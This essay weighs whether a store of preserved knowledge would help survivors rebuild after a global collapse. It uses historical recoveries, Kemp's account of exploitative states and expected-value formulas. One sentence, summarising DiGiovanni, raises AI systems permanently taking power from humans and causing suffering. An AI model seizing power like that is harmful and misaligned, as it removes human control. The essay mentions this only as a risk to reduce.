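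Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, takes a similar view in a chapter of *How worlds collapse* (Centeno, 2023). In a comment on A Happier World's video, Belfield said the chapter mainly concludes that an irrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. Belfield thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's.

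### How long each stage took

Another way to estimate recovery time is to divide industrialisation into stages and add up how long societies took to complete each one. A 2024 estimate used three stages and gave a total of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

The estimate allows about 2,000 years for the first stage, from foraging to established farming. Melinda Zeder's 2011 review of early agriculture in the Near East found roughly that interval between the first attempts at farming and a settled farming economy. For the second stage, from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society, the estimate uses work by Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer (2024). In 23 regional histories from Seshat, a large database of past societies, they found that complexity typically rose along an S-shaped curve over about 2,500 years.

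The evidence for the last stage is weaker. In the richest countries, the share of workers employed in farming began to fall around 1500, which suggests that it took about 500 years to get from the earliest industry to today's level. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could buy machines and learn from countries that had already industrialised, which nobody could do after a worldwide collapse.

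These times come from places where the change happened, so they are a poor guide to how often it would fail. No single society passed through all three stages at the typical speed, either. But the first stage would probably be much shorter for people who still have domesticated crops. Early farmers in the Near East had to turn wild grasses into wheat and barley over many generations, whereas survivors would only need to find the seed. If they kept farming throughout, the total would fall to about 3,000 years, within the range of Rodriguez's best guess. The two methods are not wholly independent, since both rely on the same history, but their rough agreement is mildly encouraging.

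Some people think even these estimates are far too long. One reader of Rodriguez's draft guessed that going from hunting and gathering to industry would take about 200 years, reasoning that invention used to be slow mainly because few people tried it, and that rulers who had heard of cannons and bombers would certainly try. Another reader, responding to similar optimism, objected that the cheap fuel and minerals would be gone.

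### What regrowth after past collapses can show

Societies have often recovered after collapsing. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, the kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire fell, and Egypt and Assyria became much weaker. The Western Roman Empire fell apart in the fifth century AD. The researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that societies recovered from both collapses within a couple of thousand years, and takes this as a reason to think permanent collapse is unlikely.

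The speed of recovery depends on what one measures. The city of Rome had about a million people at its height and did not pass that figure again until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after its decline. By then Britain, once a remote Roman province, had been industrial for well over a century. Dating the recovery by the city's population alone would put it far too late.

Neither the fall of Rome nor the Bronze Age collapse resembles a worldwide loss of industry. Michael Aird (writing as MichaelA, 2020) notes in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* that Rome's fall was gradual, left many parts of the world unaffected, and did not destroy every element of civilisation even where it struck. Egypt and Assyria outlasted the Bronze Age collapse, so the peoples of the eastern Mediterranean still had literate neighbours. Aird would want to know the type, speed and severity of a collapse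 before being confident about recovery. Garfinkel was optimistic, but also expressed little confidence in that view.

Faster disasters have been smaller or more local. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's people, but European states and trades carried on. The atomic bomb destroyed or damaged 90% of Hiroshima's buildings and killed about 140,000 people. A limited rail service and the water pumps were working again within days, and the city regained its earlier population within about ten years. But Hiroshima was one city in a country that still had farms, factories and a government. MacAskill also acknowledges that he chose strikingly quick examples of the city's recovery, and adds that large parts of it lay in ruins for years.

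Archaeologists can study many more cases, but they know less about each. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies covering the last 30,000 years, using the number of dated remains as a rough measure of population. Populations declined at some point in every region they examined. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest about 2,000. Populations that had declined more often tended to recover faster. Modern societies have little experience of such declines, so they might recover more slowly, though they are also very different from prehistoric ones.

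Where people have survived and the climate has allowed, they have repeatedly rebuilt farming societies with towns, trade and government, so the historical record supports this part of the optimists' case quite well. The record offers little evidence about regaining industry, because no society has ever lost industry for centuries and then had to recover it without outside help. A Happier World adds that no collapse on record killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so a loss of 90% or 99% would be unprecedented.

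### Farming arose many times, industry once

In a 2019 talk, the philosopher Karim Jebari argued that this gap in the record should worry us. Many societies took up farming independently, so survivors would probably do so again, but only one independently arrived at industrialisation and mass production. China and Bengal, he said, seem to have had most of the supposed ingredients, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, but had no industrial revolution. Industrialisation may therefore have required more conditions than historians usually list, and its appearance in Britain may have been a "lucky shot".

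Rodriguez describes one such near miss in Northern Song China (960–1127), which had movable type, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines. Its iron output rose sharply, but the boom later stalled. Some economic historians think that a growing market was enough to start an industrial revolution, and that Song China and perhaps Rome were unlucky. Others think that a society also needed abundant natural resources, perhaps from colonies, and still others that it needed a culture and institutions that rewarded invention. Academics have not settled which conditions were necessary, but the more there were, the rarer industrial revolutions should be.

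MichaelA replies that industry may have spread too fast for anyone else to invent it independently. Farming spread slowly, so separate peoples had thousands of years to discover it for themselves. Industrial goods and methods reached the rest of the world within decades of appearing in Britain.

Rodriguez's model supports this reply. If four separate regions each had an average wait of 10,000 years before industrialising, then once one had done so, the chance that any of the other three would do so independently in the next century would be about 3%. We should therefore expect to see only one case even if industry was bound to arise sooner or later. What We Owe The Future mentions that the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 without coming close to industry. The model weakens this evidence too, because a region with an average wait of 10,000 years would have a 61% chance of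 going 5,000 years without industrialising.

MichaelA says that this only weakens Jebari's argument and gives no positive reason to expect industry to return. The dates might provide one, since humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years before farming but developed industry only about 10,000 years after it. Another participant in the discussion took this as a sign that industry is the easier step. MichaelA pointed out that many more people were alive in the later period, so counting years may exaggerate the difference.

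The fact that industry arose once is weak evidence that it would arise again, because nobody would be asking the question in a history without it. The date is more informative. An industrial revolution about 10,000 years after farming began is 37 times as probable if the average wait is 10,000 years as if it is a million, so it is reasonable to doubt that industry is a once-in-a-million-years accident. But that date is only about four times as probable with an average wait of 10,000 years as with one of 90,000, Rodriguez's pessimistic figure, so someone who began with a strong opinion in favour of either could keep it. These ratios also assume that the yearly chance stays constant, which is doubtful when population and trade are growing. One case can rule out extreme pessimism, but I would not trust it to distinguish a 60% chance of recovery from a 95% one.

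David Manheim, another risk researcher, argued in the discussion of Jebari's talk that the comparison with the first industrial revolution leaves out the most important difference, which is that earlier societies did not know that progress in a given area was possible. Unless a collapse destroyed almost all knowledge, survivors would know that billions of people had once had flying machines and instant communication. MichaelA agreed that this awareness mattered more than how fast industry had spread.

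Manheim is surely right that survivors would not be repeating history from the start. An inventor who knows that a machine can work will keep trying after failures that would have discouraged the first person to try building it. But knowing that industry is possible has not been enough to produce it. In several of the world's poorest countries, most people still work on farms, although they have known about factories for generations and can buy machinery from abroad. Survivors would have the same knowledge but nobody to buy machinery from, though they would also face no competition from established foreign industries.

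If Manheim is right, the case for a store is weaker in one respect, because survivors could learn that flight is possible from a rusting aircraft as well as from a book. The store would then be useful mainly for the details.

### A funder's doubts

In 2019 Jeffrey Ladish asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, to pay for five months of research. Ladish wanted to find out whether a project to preserve essential knowledge, skills and "social technology" through a collapse would be feasible, and at what scale.

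The fund's reviewer was more hesitant than enthusiastic, because they had not yet heard of a collapse that seemed likely and that people could take concrete precautions against. The reviewer doubted that many disasters would kill more than 90% of people without killing everyone, and wanted to know whether a smaller loss could cause a lasting collapse. They were also unsure whether anyone could predict what would hold survivors back, or whether a recovered civilisation would be any safer than ours. The reviewer saw value in individual researchers working on these questions, but did not want to build an organisation around recovery or take scarce money away from preventing catastrophes.

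Ladish later spent a couple of months on the subject and concluded that there were plausible ways for civilisation to collapse in the next hundred years, with a probability above 1%, but that most such collapses would be temporary. Complete recovery would probably take between a few decades and a couple of hundred years. Ladish thought the best way to help would be to work with states, since even wealthy individuals lack the people and infrastructure to rebuild on the necessary scale, and considered seed banks and archives decent measures but far less likely to have long-term effects. Ladish lacked the skills and resources for a project involving states, and so moved on to other risks.

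Ladish's examples of post-war Germany and Japan do suggest that organised states can rebuild ruined economies quickly, but both had help from a rich country that the war had left intact. One reader also objected that the advice assumes some states would still function. In a disaster that leaves governments standing, officials who can ration fuel and keep engineers at work would probably do more than any archive. But if a collapse destroyed institutions across the world, there might be no state to help, and a knowledge store is one of the few preparations that do not need one. Ladish's conclusion is therefore most persuasive for milder disasters, from which recovery is most likely anyway.

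### A shorter dark age

Even if survivors are almost certain to rebuild, a store could help them do it sooner. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Dartnell argues that many inventions make immediate sense once somebody explains them, so a few well-chosen instructions could let survivors skip to the right technique and "cut out hundreds of years of fumbling around in the dark".

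If survivors without useful books would take 2,000 years to regain industry, and a store doubled their speed, the most Rodriguez allows for knowledge, they would finish 1,000 years earlier. At her figure of a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction each year, the risk that a natural disaster would kill them first would fall from about 0.23% to 0.11%, so the store would hardly change the chance that civilisation returned. If ordinary libraries had a 90% chance of providing the same help, the store would bring recovery forward by an average of 100 years rather than 1,000, and by less after allowing for the chance that nobody finds or understands it.

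A century is still about four generations, and some of the benefit of a knowledge store would come before industry recovered. Rodriguez attributes much of the rise in life expectancy since 1800, from about 35 years to over 70, to simple measures such as latrines, handwashing and a drink of clean water, sugar and salt for people with diarrhoea. Instructions for these would fit on a few printed pages, and survivors could use them in the first year after a collapse.

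## The case that recovery could lead somewhere bad

Helping survivors regain industry is good only if it leads to a better society than they would otherwise have had. Defenders of preserving the chance to recover can answer that nobody has to settle this in advance, because survivors could see where they were heading and turn back. In the earlier worked example, the freedom to turn back raised the value of preservation from 1 to 5, against a cost of 2, so the store was worth building only because survivors had that freedom. Several writers on the long-term future doubt that people on a very bad path would have it.

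### Who could call a halt?

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, collects several versions of this doubt, all of them about extinction. Someone unsure whether humanity's future will be good might still want to prevent extinction, because survivors can shut everything down later, whereas extinction can't be reversed. The post replies that the people with the most reason to shut everything down are the least likely to do it. In the worst futures, those in charge would lack either the ability to coordinate a shutdown or the desire for one. If they had both, it is hard to see how things would have become so bad.

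Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider what later generations would need in order to use the option, taking as an example a decision not to settle other planets because doing so would cause more suffering than happiness. People would have to understand the consequences, have good enough values to care about them, and be willing to give up the economic gains. They would also have to stop everyone else, since a single group that went ahead could undo the decision. People might have to meet a high standard on every count, so a little moral progress may achieve nothing. People good enough to meet that standard would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we would.

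They also tried to model the size of the effect. With a 90% range for the value of the future running from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, people who always chose correctly would gain about 0.22, so later generations would capture about a third of the possible benefit.

Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* addresses people whose main moral concern is to reduce suffering and other bad things. They might plan to prevent extinction now and leave the moral philosophy to later generations. In the passage that the forum post quotes, Gloor objects that this plan works only if careful, open-minded altruists end up in control, and in that case they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point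 of no return and leave compassionate people with no say.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) describes two ways this could happen. People might spread to distant star systems before they had thought through their values together, and the distances would then make it very hard to coordinate. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans and go on to cause the suffering themselves.

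Another difficulty is that the people who suffer are often not the people who choose. In a recovered society that kept slaves, the slaves would have the strongest reason to turn back but the least power to do so. *The expected value of the long term future* poses a related dilemma. If our descendants are selfish and profit from the suffering of the powerless, we may not want to give them the option. If they are altruistic, we have good reason to want civilisation to continue, but that reason is more general than option value.

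### From extinction to recovery

One reader asked for a narrower title for the forum post, because the existing one suggests that keeping options open never works. The post's objection is to one particular use of option value, and it needs some adapting to apply to a collapse. People who have lost industry have no starships or AI systems, so both of DiGiovanni's mechanisms would come into play only long after a recovery. The decision also differs, because survivors would be choosing whether to industrialise and would go on living either way.

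Stopping everyone would still be hard after a collapse, and perhaps harder. Suppose survivors live in 50 separate regions, and each has a 95% chance of deciding against industry if industry looks likely to end badly. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 hold back is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The first region to industrialise would also have better weapons, which would give its neighbours a strong reason to follow. Regions that could talk to one another might be more likely to hold back, but after a collapse many would have no contact with each other.

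Another reader of the post remarked that the argument works best when the person keeping the options open is the one who will later choose, and that humanity as a whole might choose very differently. The builders of a knowledge store would be long dead when somebody opened it, and that person might be a village schoolteacher or a warlord who wanted to make gunpowder.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz partly link extinction to collapse. They think that a catastrophe short of extinction could leave people racing to develop dangerous technology while resources are scarce and politics unstable. It might also interrupt the social progress of recent centuries, and we cannot be confident that this progress would start again because we hardly understand what has driven it. It is very uncertain how much worse the survivors' values would be, but if they were worse, survivors would be more likely to need to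 turn back and less likely to do so.

### How often people would have to refuse

In the worked example, recovery is worth +10 or −8 with equal probability, and preservation is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, where *q* is the chance that the truth comes out in time. But people also need the power and the motive to refuse a bad outcome, so *q* should instead be the chance that they refuse it. Preservation is still worth more than its cost of 2 only if *q* is above 0.25.

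Even if each condition is likely to hold, *q* could be below a quarter. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people learn the truth in time, a 60% chance that those who learn it have the power to stop, and a 60% chance that those with the power want to use it. Then *q* is 0.6³, or about 0.22, and the store is worth slightly less than it costs. If *q* were one third, roughly the share of the benefit in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the store would be worth 2.3, just enough to cover its cost. Their model is about settling space, though, so this is a very loose guide.

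Using a single *q* also makes the objection look weaker than it is, because people may refuse mildly bad outcomes much more often than terrible ones. Suppose that half of the bad outcomes are worth −2 and people refuse them 90% of the time, while the other half are worth −14 and people refuse them only 5% of the time. The average bad outcome is still −8, and people refuse bad outcomes 47.5% of the time overall. Putting 0.475 into the formula gives 2.9, which would make the store a good buy. The correct sum is

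½ × 10 − ¼ × 0.1 × 2 − ¼ × 0.95 × 14 ≈ 1.6,

which is less than the store costs. The *q* that belongs in the formula is the share of the expected harm that people avoid, and here that is only about 16%.

People might also refuse a recovery that would have been good. For example, landowners might keep factories out for fear of losing their serfs. If this happens with probability *r*, the value of preservation falls to 1 + 4*q* − 5*r*. With *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.2, the value is 2, and the store only breaks even.

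Nobody has good evidence about *q* for the survivors of a global collapse. But the calculation shows that a defender of the store has to think either that survivors would avoid at least a quarter of the harm or that the good outcome is more likely than the bad one. It isn't enough that survivors could turn back.

### Who gained from past collapses

The record of past societies is a second reason to doubt that recovery would go well. Luke Kemp, a researcher on collapse at the University of Cambridge, thinks "civilisation" has always been a flattering name for them. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) instead calls them "Goliaths", collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. On Kemp's figures, the Roman Republic was at war for well over 90% of the years between 410 and 101 BC, and the Roman Empire enslaved 100 to 200 million people.

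If states treated most of their people like this, many people may have been better off after those states fell. Kemp thinks we rarely hear this because the rich left most of the writing and ruins. When the Old Kingdom of Egypt broke up, around 2181 BC, a provincial governor named Ankhtifi had an inscription carved in his tomb claiming that people in Upper Egypt were so hungry that they ate their children. Kemp accepts that there was probably a drought and more fighting, but finds little evidence of mass starvation or cannibalism. Meanwhile, the tombs of ordinary people became richer and more common. The *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a later set of poems about the period, complains that servants speak freely and poor men own beds.

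Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991 after more than twenty years of dictatorship under Mohamed Siad Barre. A decade later, maternal mortality had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Most measures of development had also improved relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia, which makes it less likely that a regional trend explains the gains. School enrolment and adult literacy fell, which Kemp attributes mainly to the withdrawal of foreign aid.

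Another of Kemp's examples, from the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'*, is that people became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. But skeletons can show how well people lived after a collapse without showing how many died in it. If a famine kills a third of a province and leaves the rest with more land each, average height may rise. Kemp acknowledges such costs in *Goliath's Curse*, which lists mass displacement, violence, the end of long-distance trade, the loss of writing and some technologies, and large-scale loss of life, and describes collapse as having "costs and benefits, winners and losers".

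However, Kemp told the same interviewer that past collapses were regional and often helped most people, but that one now would be global and disastrous for everyone. The book gives some of the reasons. States hold around 10,000 nuclear warheads. The average European uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, including heating and transport, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age forager. More than half of the world's people live in cities, which past collapses tended to hit hardest. Penguin, the book's publisher, summarises the choice as learning to control Goliath democratically or facing a collapse that may be our last. Somalia's collapse also differed from a global one, because Somalis could still trade with a working world economy after their state fell.

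Kemp's history is more relevant to what survivors might build afterwards. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he named three conditions that tend to produce Goliaths:

- food that rulers can see, steal and store, such as grain;
- weapons that a small group can keep to itself, such as bronze swords;
- land that people cannot easily leave.

New Guinea illustrates the first condition. People there began farming at about the same time as the Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which are hard to store for long, and never formed a state.

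A knowledge store that contained wheat seed and instructions for working metal would supply the first condition and help with the second. The third would be weaker than it is now, because a collapse that killed most people would leave plenty of empty land to escape to, at least until the population grew back. But these conditions don't determine the outcome. Kemp also describes large cities in the Indus Valley with no sign of a ruling hierarchy, and farmers in the Carpathian Basin who seem to have had customs that prevented anyone from growing much richer than the rest. Otchere (2026), reviewing the book in *'Goliath's Curse'*, calls Kemp's account of how states arose debatable but accepts that the rise of Goliaths mattered a great deal.

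If the bad outcome were an agrarian empire, it would probably not last for ever, but another might well replace it. In Kemp's data, the average state lasted 326 years, and the average empire of more than a million square kilometres only 155. Yet dozens of later kingdoms and empires imitated Rome, and somebody enslaved by a later empire would gain little from the fall of earlier ones. The survivors' descendants would need to escape the whole pattern before industry gave rulers stronger means of holding on to power.

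### Reasons to help anyway

Critics of option value still give it some weight. Gloor concedes that a careful version of the argument makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. One reason is that our descendants will know more and might discover that inaction carries larger risks than we thought. Brauner and Grosse-Holz regard the kind of option value they consider as small but very unlikely to be negative, and conclude that reducing extinction risk is good on most of the moral views they consider.

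These writers also do not want to make extinction more likely. The forum post explicitly rules this out and recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. The corresponding advice about collapse would be to put some effort into making a recovery go well, rather than to destroy stored knowledge.

Withholding help would also do harm that is far more certain than a tyranny several centuries away. Kemp thinks well of life without states but sees reasons to prefer life in modern Denmark, and he reports that only about half of the children born to prehistoric and other stateless foragers reached puberty. If 80 million survivors had 40 births a year for every 1,000 people, an assumed but plausible rate, 3.2 million children would be born each year. If half of them died before puberty, 160 million children would die in a century. Hygiene and simple medicine could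 prevent many of these deaths without any industry. It would be hard to justify withholding instructions for hygiene and medicine on the grounds that a descendant of the survivors might build a bad empire.

These deaths also change the calculation, because the example treated a world without recovery as worth 0. Suppose such a world is instead worth −*L*, where *L* measures the harm of a prolonged collapse, and the values of the two recoveries stay the same. If survivors can never turn back (*q* = 0), preserving the means of recovery is better than preserving nothing by 1 + *L*, before subtracting the cost of 2. The store is therefore worth building if *L* is greater than 1, a tenth of the value of the good outcome.

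Whether *L* is that large depends on how far ahead one looks. Someone concerned with the next few centuries could easily think it is, but someone who expects a recovered civilisation to last for millions of years would see a few centuries of high child mortality as a tiny fraction of what is at stake, and would still worry about *q*. So the harm to survivors is a strong reply to people who discount the far future, but a weak one to the writers who raised the objection.

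Those writers have more reason to care about improving a recovery. *Supplement*, an essay on the case for better futures, approximates the value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by how well things go if we do, and argues that work on the second factor deserves comparable priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering likewise thinks that people who disagree about extinction can agree on making the worst outcomes less likely.

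In the worked example, this would mean raising the chance of the good outcome above one half. If *p* is that chance and nobody can turn back, a store is worth 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), which exceeds its cost of 2 when *p* is above about 56%. Raising *p* from 50% to 60% would add as much value as raising *q* from 0 to 0.45. Builders can also work on *p* while they are alive, for example by leaving out information about weapons or by explaining how people have kept rulers in check, whereas *q* depends largely on people they will never meet. But they would have to know which contents help. DiGiovanni points out the same difficulty with any plan to better equip later generations, since a feature meant to help them reduce suffering might hinder them instead.

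## Weighing a better chance of recovery against a worse path

So far, the worked example has assumed that survivors recover if and only if somebody preserves the means of recovery. If Rodriguez is right, most survivors would rebuild anyway. A store would then mostly reach people who would have regained industry without it, though it could still change what sort of society they built.

A fuller calculation needs four numbers, all of which take for granted that a collapse has happened:

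- *p*₀ is the chance of recovery without a store, and *p*₁ the chance with one;
- *v*₀ is the expected value of the recovered civilisation without a store, averaged over good and bad outcomes, and *v*₁ the same with one.

A world that never recovers counts as 0. The gain from building the store is then

*p*₁*v*₁ − *p*₀*v*₀ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*v*₁ + *p*₀(*v*₁ − *v*₀).

The term (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*v*₁ is the value of the extra recoveries, and *p*₀(*v*₁ − *v*₀) is the value gained or lost by changing the path of worlds that would have recovered anyway. Suppose a store raises the chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the value of a recovered civilisation from 100 to 95. The extra recoveries add 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 and the worse path subtracts 0.50 × 5 = 2.5, so the store raises expected value by 2.25.

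Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the effect of any action in nearly the same way, into "existential impact", (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*v*₀, and "trajectory impact", *p*₁(*v*₁ − *v*₀). Here these are 5 and −2.75, so the total is still 2.25. The two versions differ only in which term includes the damage to the extra recoveries, so the share of a store's effect attributed to the path means little. The decision whether to build the store should depend on the total.

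### How much damage a store can afford

If *v*₀ is positive, the store helps whenever *p*₁*v*₁ is greater than *p*₀*v*₀, which is the same as

*v*₁ / *v*₀ > *p*₀ / *p*₁.

The store can therefore cause a loss of value of at most 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ and still break even. A store that made recovery certain could offset a loss of at most 1 − *p*₀.

| Chance of recovery without a store | Chance with a store | Largest loss of value this store can offset | Largest loss a perfect store could offset |
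|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | about 5% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | about 9% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 80% |

Across 100 collapses, a store that raises the chance of recovery from 0.90 to 0.95 adds five recoveries, but it also alters the 90 that would have happened without it. Slight damage to each of those 90 cancels the benefit of the extra five. A store that raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.40 adds 20 recoveries and alters only 20 others, so it can do a lot of damage to those before the harm outweighs the benefit. The more likely recovery is without a store, the more the store's value depends on how it changes the path civilisation takes.

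If the chance of recovery without a store is 97%, the low end of Rodriguez's main range, even a perfect store could not make up for a loss of more than 3% in the value of the society that recovers. Nobody can predict the value of a future society to within 3%. Anyone who accepts her figures therefore can't use this calculation to show that a store would be safe, but can conclude that its builders should care a great deal about what they put in it.

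An example from Forethought corresponds to the top row of the table. In it, advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. The expected value is 1.00 × 95 = 95 with the world government and 0.99 × 100 = 99 without it. Forethought concludes that always minimising existential risk would mean choosing the worse option.

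The same arithmetic applies to improvements. MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that its future if it survives would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain, because 0.80 × 12.5 = 1.00 × 10. Likewise, if survivors of a collapse had an 80% chance of recovering, making the recovered society 25% better would do as much good as making recovery certain.

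*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival Is Unlikely*, a reply to MacAskill, argues that people should not focus on the quality of the future when survival is improbable. The formula partly supports this. Raising the chance of recovery by one percentage point is worth as much as making the recovered society 20% better if the chance starts at 5%, but only about 1% better if it starts at 95%.

### Where the three positions part

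People could use this formula whether they want to keep recovery possible, expect it to happen anyway or fear where it would lead. They would put in different numbers, such as these invented ones.

| View | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | *v*₀ | *v*₁ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors may never rebuild without help | 0.60 | 0.70 | 100 | 100 | +10 |
| Survivors would almost certainly rebuild | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100 | 100 | +1 |
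| A store would put them on a worse path | 0.60 | 0.70 | 100 | 80 | −4 |
| Recovery would be bad, with or without a store | 0.60 | 0.70 | −20 | −20 | −2 |

The people in the top two rows disagree only about the chances of recovery. Both think the store does some good, but a gain of 1 may not justify the cost when the money could help prevent a collapse instead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has published a guess somewhere between theirs, that full recovery is significantly more likely than not, but highly uncertain.

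The bottom two rows separate two worries that are easy to confuse. The first is that a store would make the recovered society worse, which is a claim about *v*₁ − *v*₀. The second is that a recovered society would be bad even without a store, which is a claim about *v*₀. Choosing better books could fully resolve the first worry without addressing the second.

Even if survivors would rebuild anyway, a badly chosen store can do more harm than wasting money. Combining the chances in the second row with the values in the third gives 0.98 × 80 − 0.97 × 100, a loss of 18.6. This loss is more than four times as large as in the third row because survivors are more likely to have a good recovery without the store.

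Some disagreements affect more than one number. A shortage of easily mined coal would lower *p*₀, but it might lower *p*₁ just as far because a book cannot replace coal, so it may not strengthen the case for a store. If survivors could recognise a bad recovery and refuse it, both chances of recovery would fall and the value of the remaining recoveries would rise. By contrast, whether written instructions can restore lost skills mainly affects the gap between *p*₀ and *p*₁.

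### If recovery would be bad on average

*v*₀ can be negative even if most recoveries are good. If 99% of them were worth +1 and 1% were worth −200, the average would be about −1. Forethought points out that such a negative average is very likely on moral views that put a fairly low limit on how good a future can be but none on how bad. Humans might one day reach roughly 10²² star systems, and on such a view even a minuscule chance that somebody would fill them with suffering could outweigh every good outcome. Forethought treats this as a problem for these views, since they could recommend human extinction.

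When *v*₀ is negative, a store that leaves the path unchanged does harm, because it makes a bad recovery more likely. It helps only if *p*₁*v*₁ is greater than *p*₀*v*₀. The percentages in the table still apply, but they now give the improvement in the path that the store needs to break even, instead of the largest loss it can cause without doing net harm. If the store raises the chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.55 and *v*₀ is −100, *v*₁ has to be better than about −91. If it raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.40, *v*₁ has to be less than half as bad as *v*₀.

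Someone who expects a recovered society to be bad, but thinks recovery is nearly certain, has a good reason to support a carefully designed store. If the store raised the chance of recovery from 0.90 to 0.95, making the recovered society a little over 5% less bad would be enough to justify it. A pessimist who thinks recovery is unlikely should usually prefer to leave the survivors without a store, at least if only the long-run future counts.

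### From the shelf to the factory

The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

- the store survives the catastrophe and the years after it;
- somebody finds it in time to use it;
- the people who find it understand it;
- it is decisive, meaning that they rebuild industry with it and never would have without it.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, set out a similar chain of conditions for a much more ambitious archive. They propose leaving data and human DNA on the Moon for whatever species builds the next civilisation, perhaps 100 million years from now. The archive would have to last that long, and the new civilisation would have to find it and be willing and able to recreate humans. Turchin and Denkenberger think a single small package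 would most likely be lost, so they suggest marking the site with a large geometric figure of craters or trenches.

An archive for human survivors would not have to last nearly as long, but the survivors would still have to find it. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, warn that survivors who don't know about stores on Earth may not discover them for a long time. They propose keeping a store on the Moon for people living there and updating it from Earth by laser. Those people could find the store easily, but its usefulness would depend on their settlement being able to support itself without Earth.

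A knowledge store is decisive only in a limited range of disasters. Survivors who still have working farms and engineers can probably manage without one, and instructions for building a lathe will not save survivors if nothing will grow. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, found the same problem with refuges, which are well-stocked shelters staffed by people trained to rebuild. Many of the catastrophes people propose would do too much or too little damage for a refuge to help.

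Suppose there is a 50% chance that a store survives, a 40% chance that somebody then finds it, and a 50% chance that the finders understand it. Suppose also that one group of readers in five would never rebuild without it, and that knowledge is what half of those groups lack, which makes the chance of being decisive 10%. The four chances multiply to

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The store raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 81%, so by the break-even formula it can offset an average loss of only about 1.2%. That average includes the nine cases in ten in which the store has no effect on the path because nobody reads and understands it. Among people who do understand it, the chance of recovery rises from 80% to 90%, and the store breaks even if it makes their society 11% worse.

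The chances of survival, discovery and understanding therefore affect how much good or harm the store does, but not which of the two it does. Doubling the number of copies that people find would double the benefit of a helpful store and the harm of a damaging one. Whether the store is helpful depends on how often it is decisive and how it affects its readers' society.

This assumes that a store can influence only people who understand it. A priesthood might form around tablets that nobody could read, changing society's path without helping anyone to smelt iron. It also assumes that those who find the store are as likely as anybody else to need it, but survivors with schools, surplus food and time to explore ruins may be the most likely both to find and understand a store and to recover without one. If a store were decisive for only one group of readers in fifty, the gain in the chance of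 recovery would fall from one percentage point to 0.2.

### Which recoveries would a store add?

Using a single *v*₁ assumes that the recoveries a store adds are typical, but they may not be. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) illustrates the general point with war. The future may be very good if humans are naturally peaceful, and terrible if they are incurably violent. A world war is more likely to destroy the violent world, so efforts to prevent such a war disproportionately save the worse future. Efforts to prevent an asteroid strike don't have this effect, because an asteroid is equally likely to hit either world.

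Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a numerical example of a similar case. In the example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, its future is worth 19% of the best feasible one and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, its future is worth 1% and the risk is 38%. The average future is worth 10%. But if people learn that only their intervention prevented a catastrophe, they should be 95% confident that they live in the badly run world, so the future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average.

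A store could have the same problem if it mainly rescued societies that would otherwise have failed through constant fighting or predatory rulers. Suppose it raises the chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.55, and a typical recovery is worth 100 but the added ones are worth only 20. The added recoveries then raise expected value by 1 instead of 5, and a 2% fall in the value of the other recoveries would cancel that gain. This discount would not apply to societies that would otherwise have failed only because they had lost technical knowledge, such as how to make cement.

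### What the four numbers leave out

Counting a world without recovery as 0 ignores the lives of everyone in it and the chance that another species would later build a civilisation. On a scale where a recovered civilisation is worth 100, a store that raises the chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.55 could offset a 9% loss in that civilisation's value if a world without recovery is worth 0. It could offset only 4.5% if that world is worth 50, but almost 14% if life without industry is bad enough to make it worth −50.

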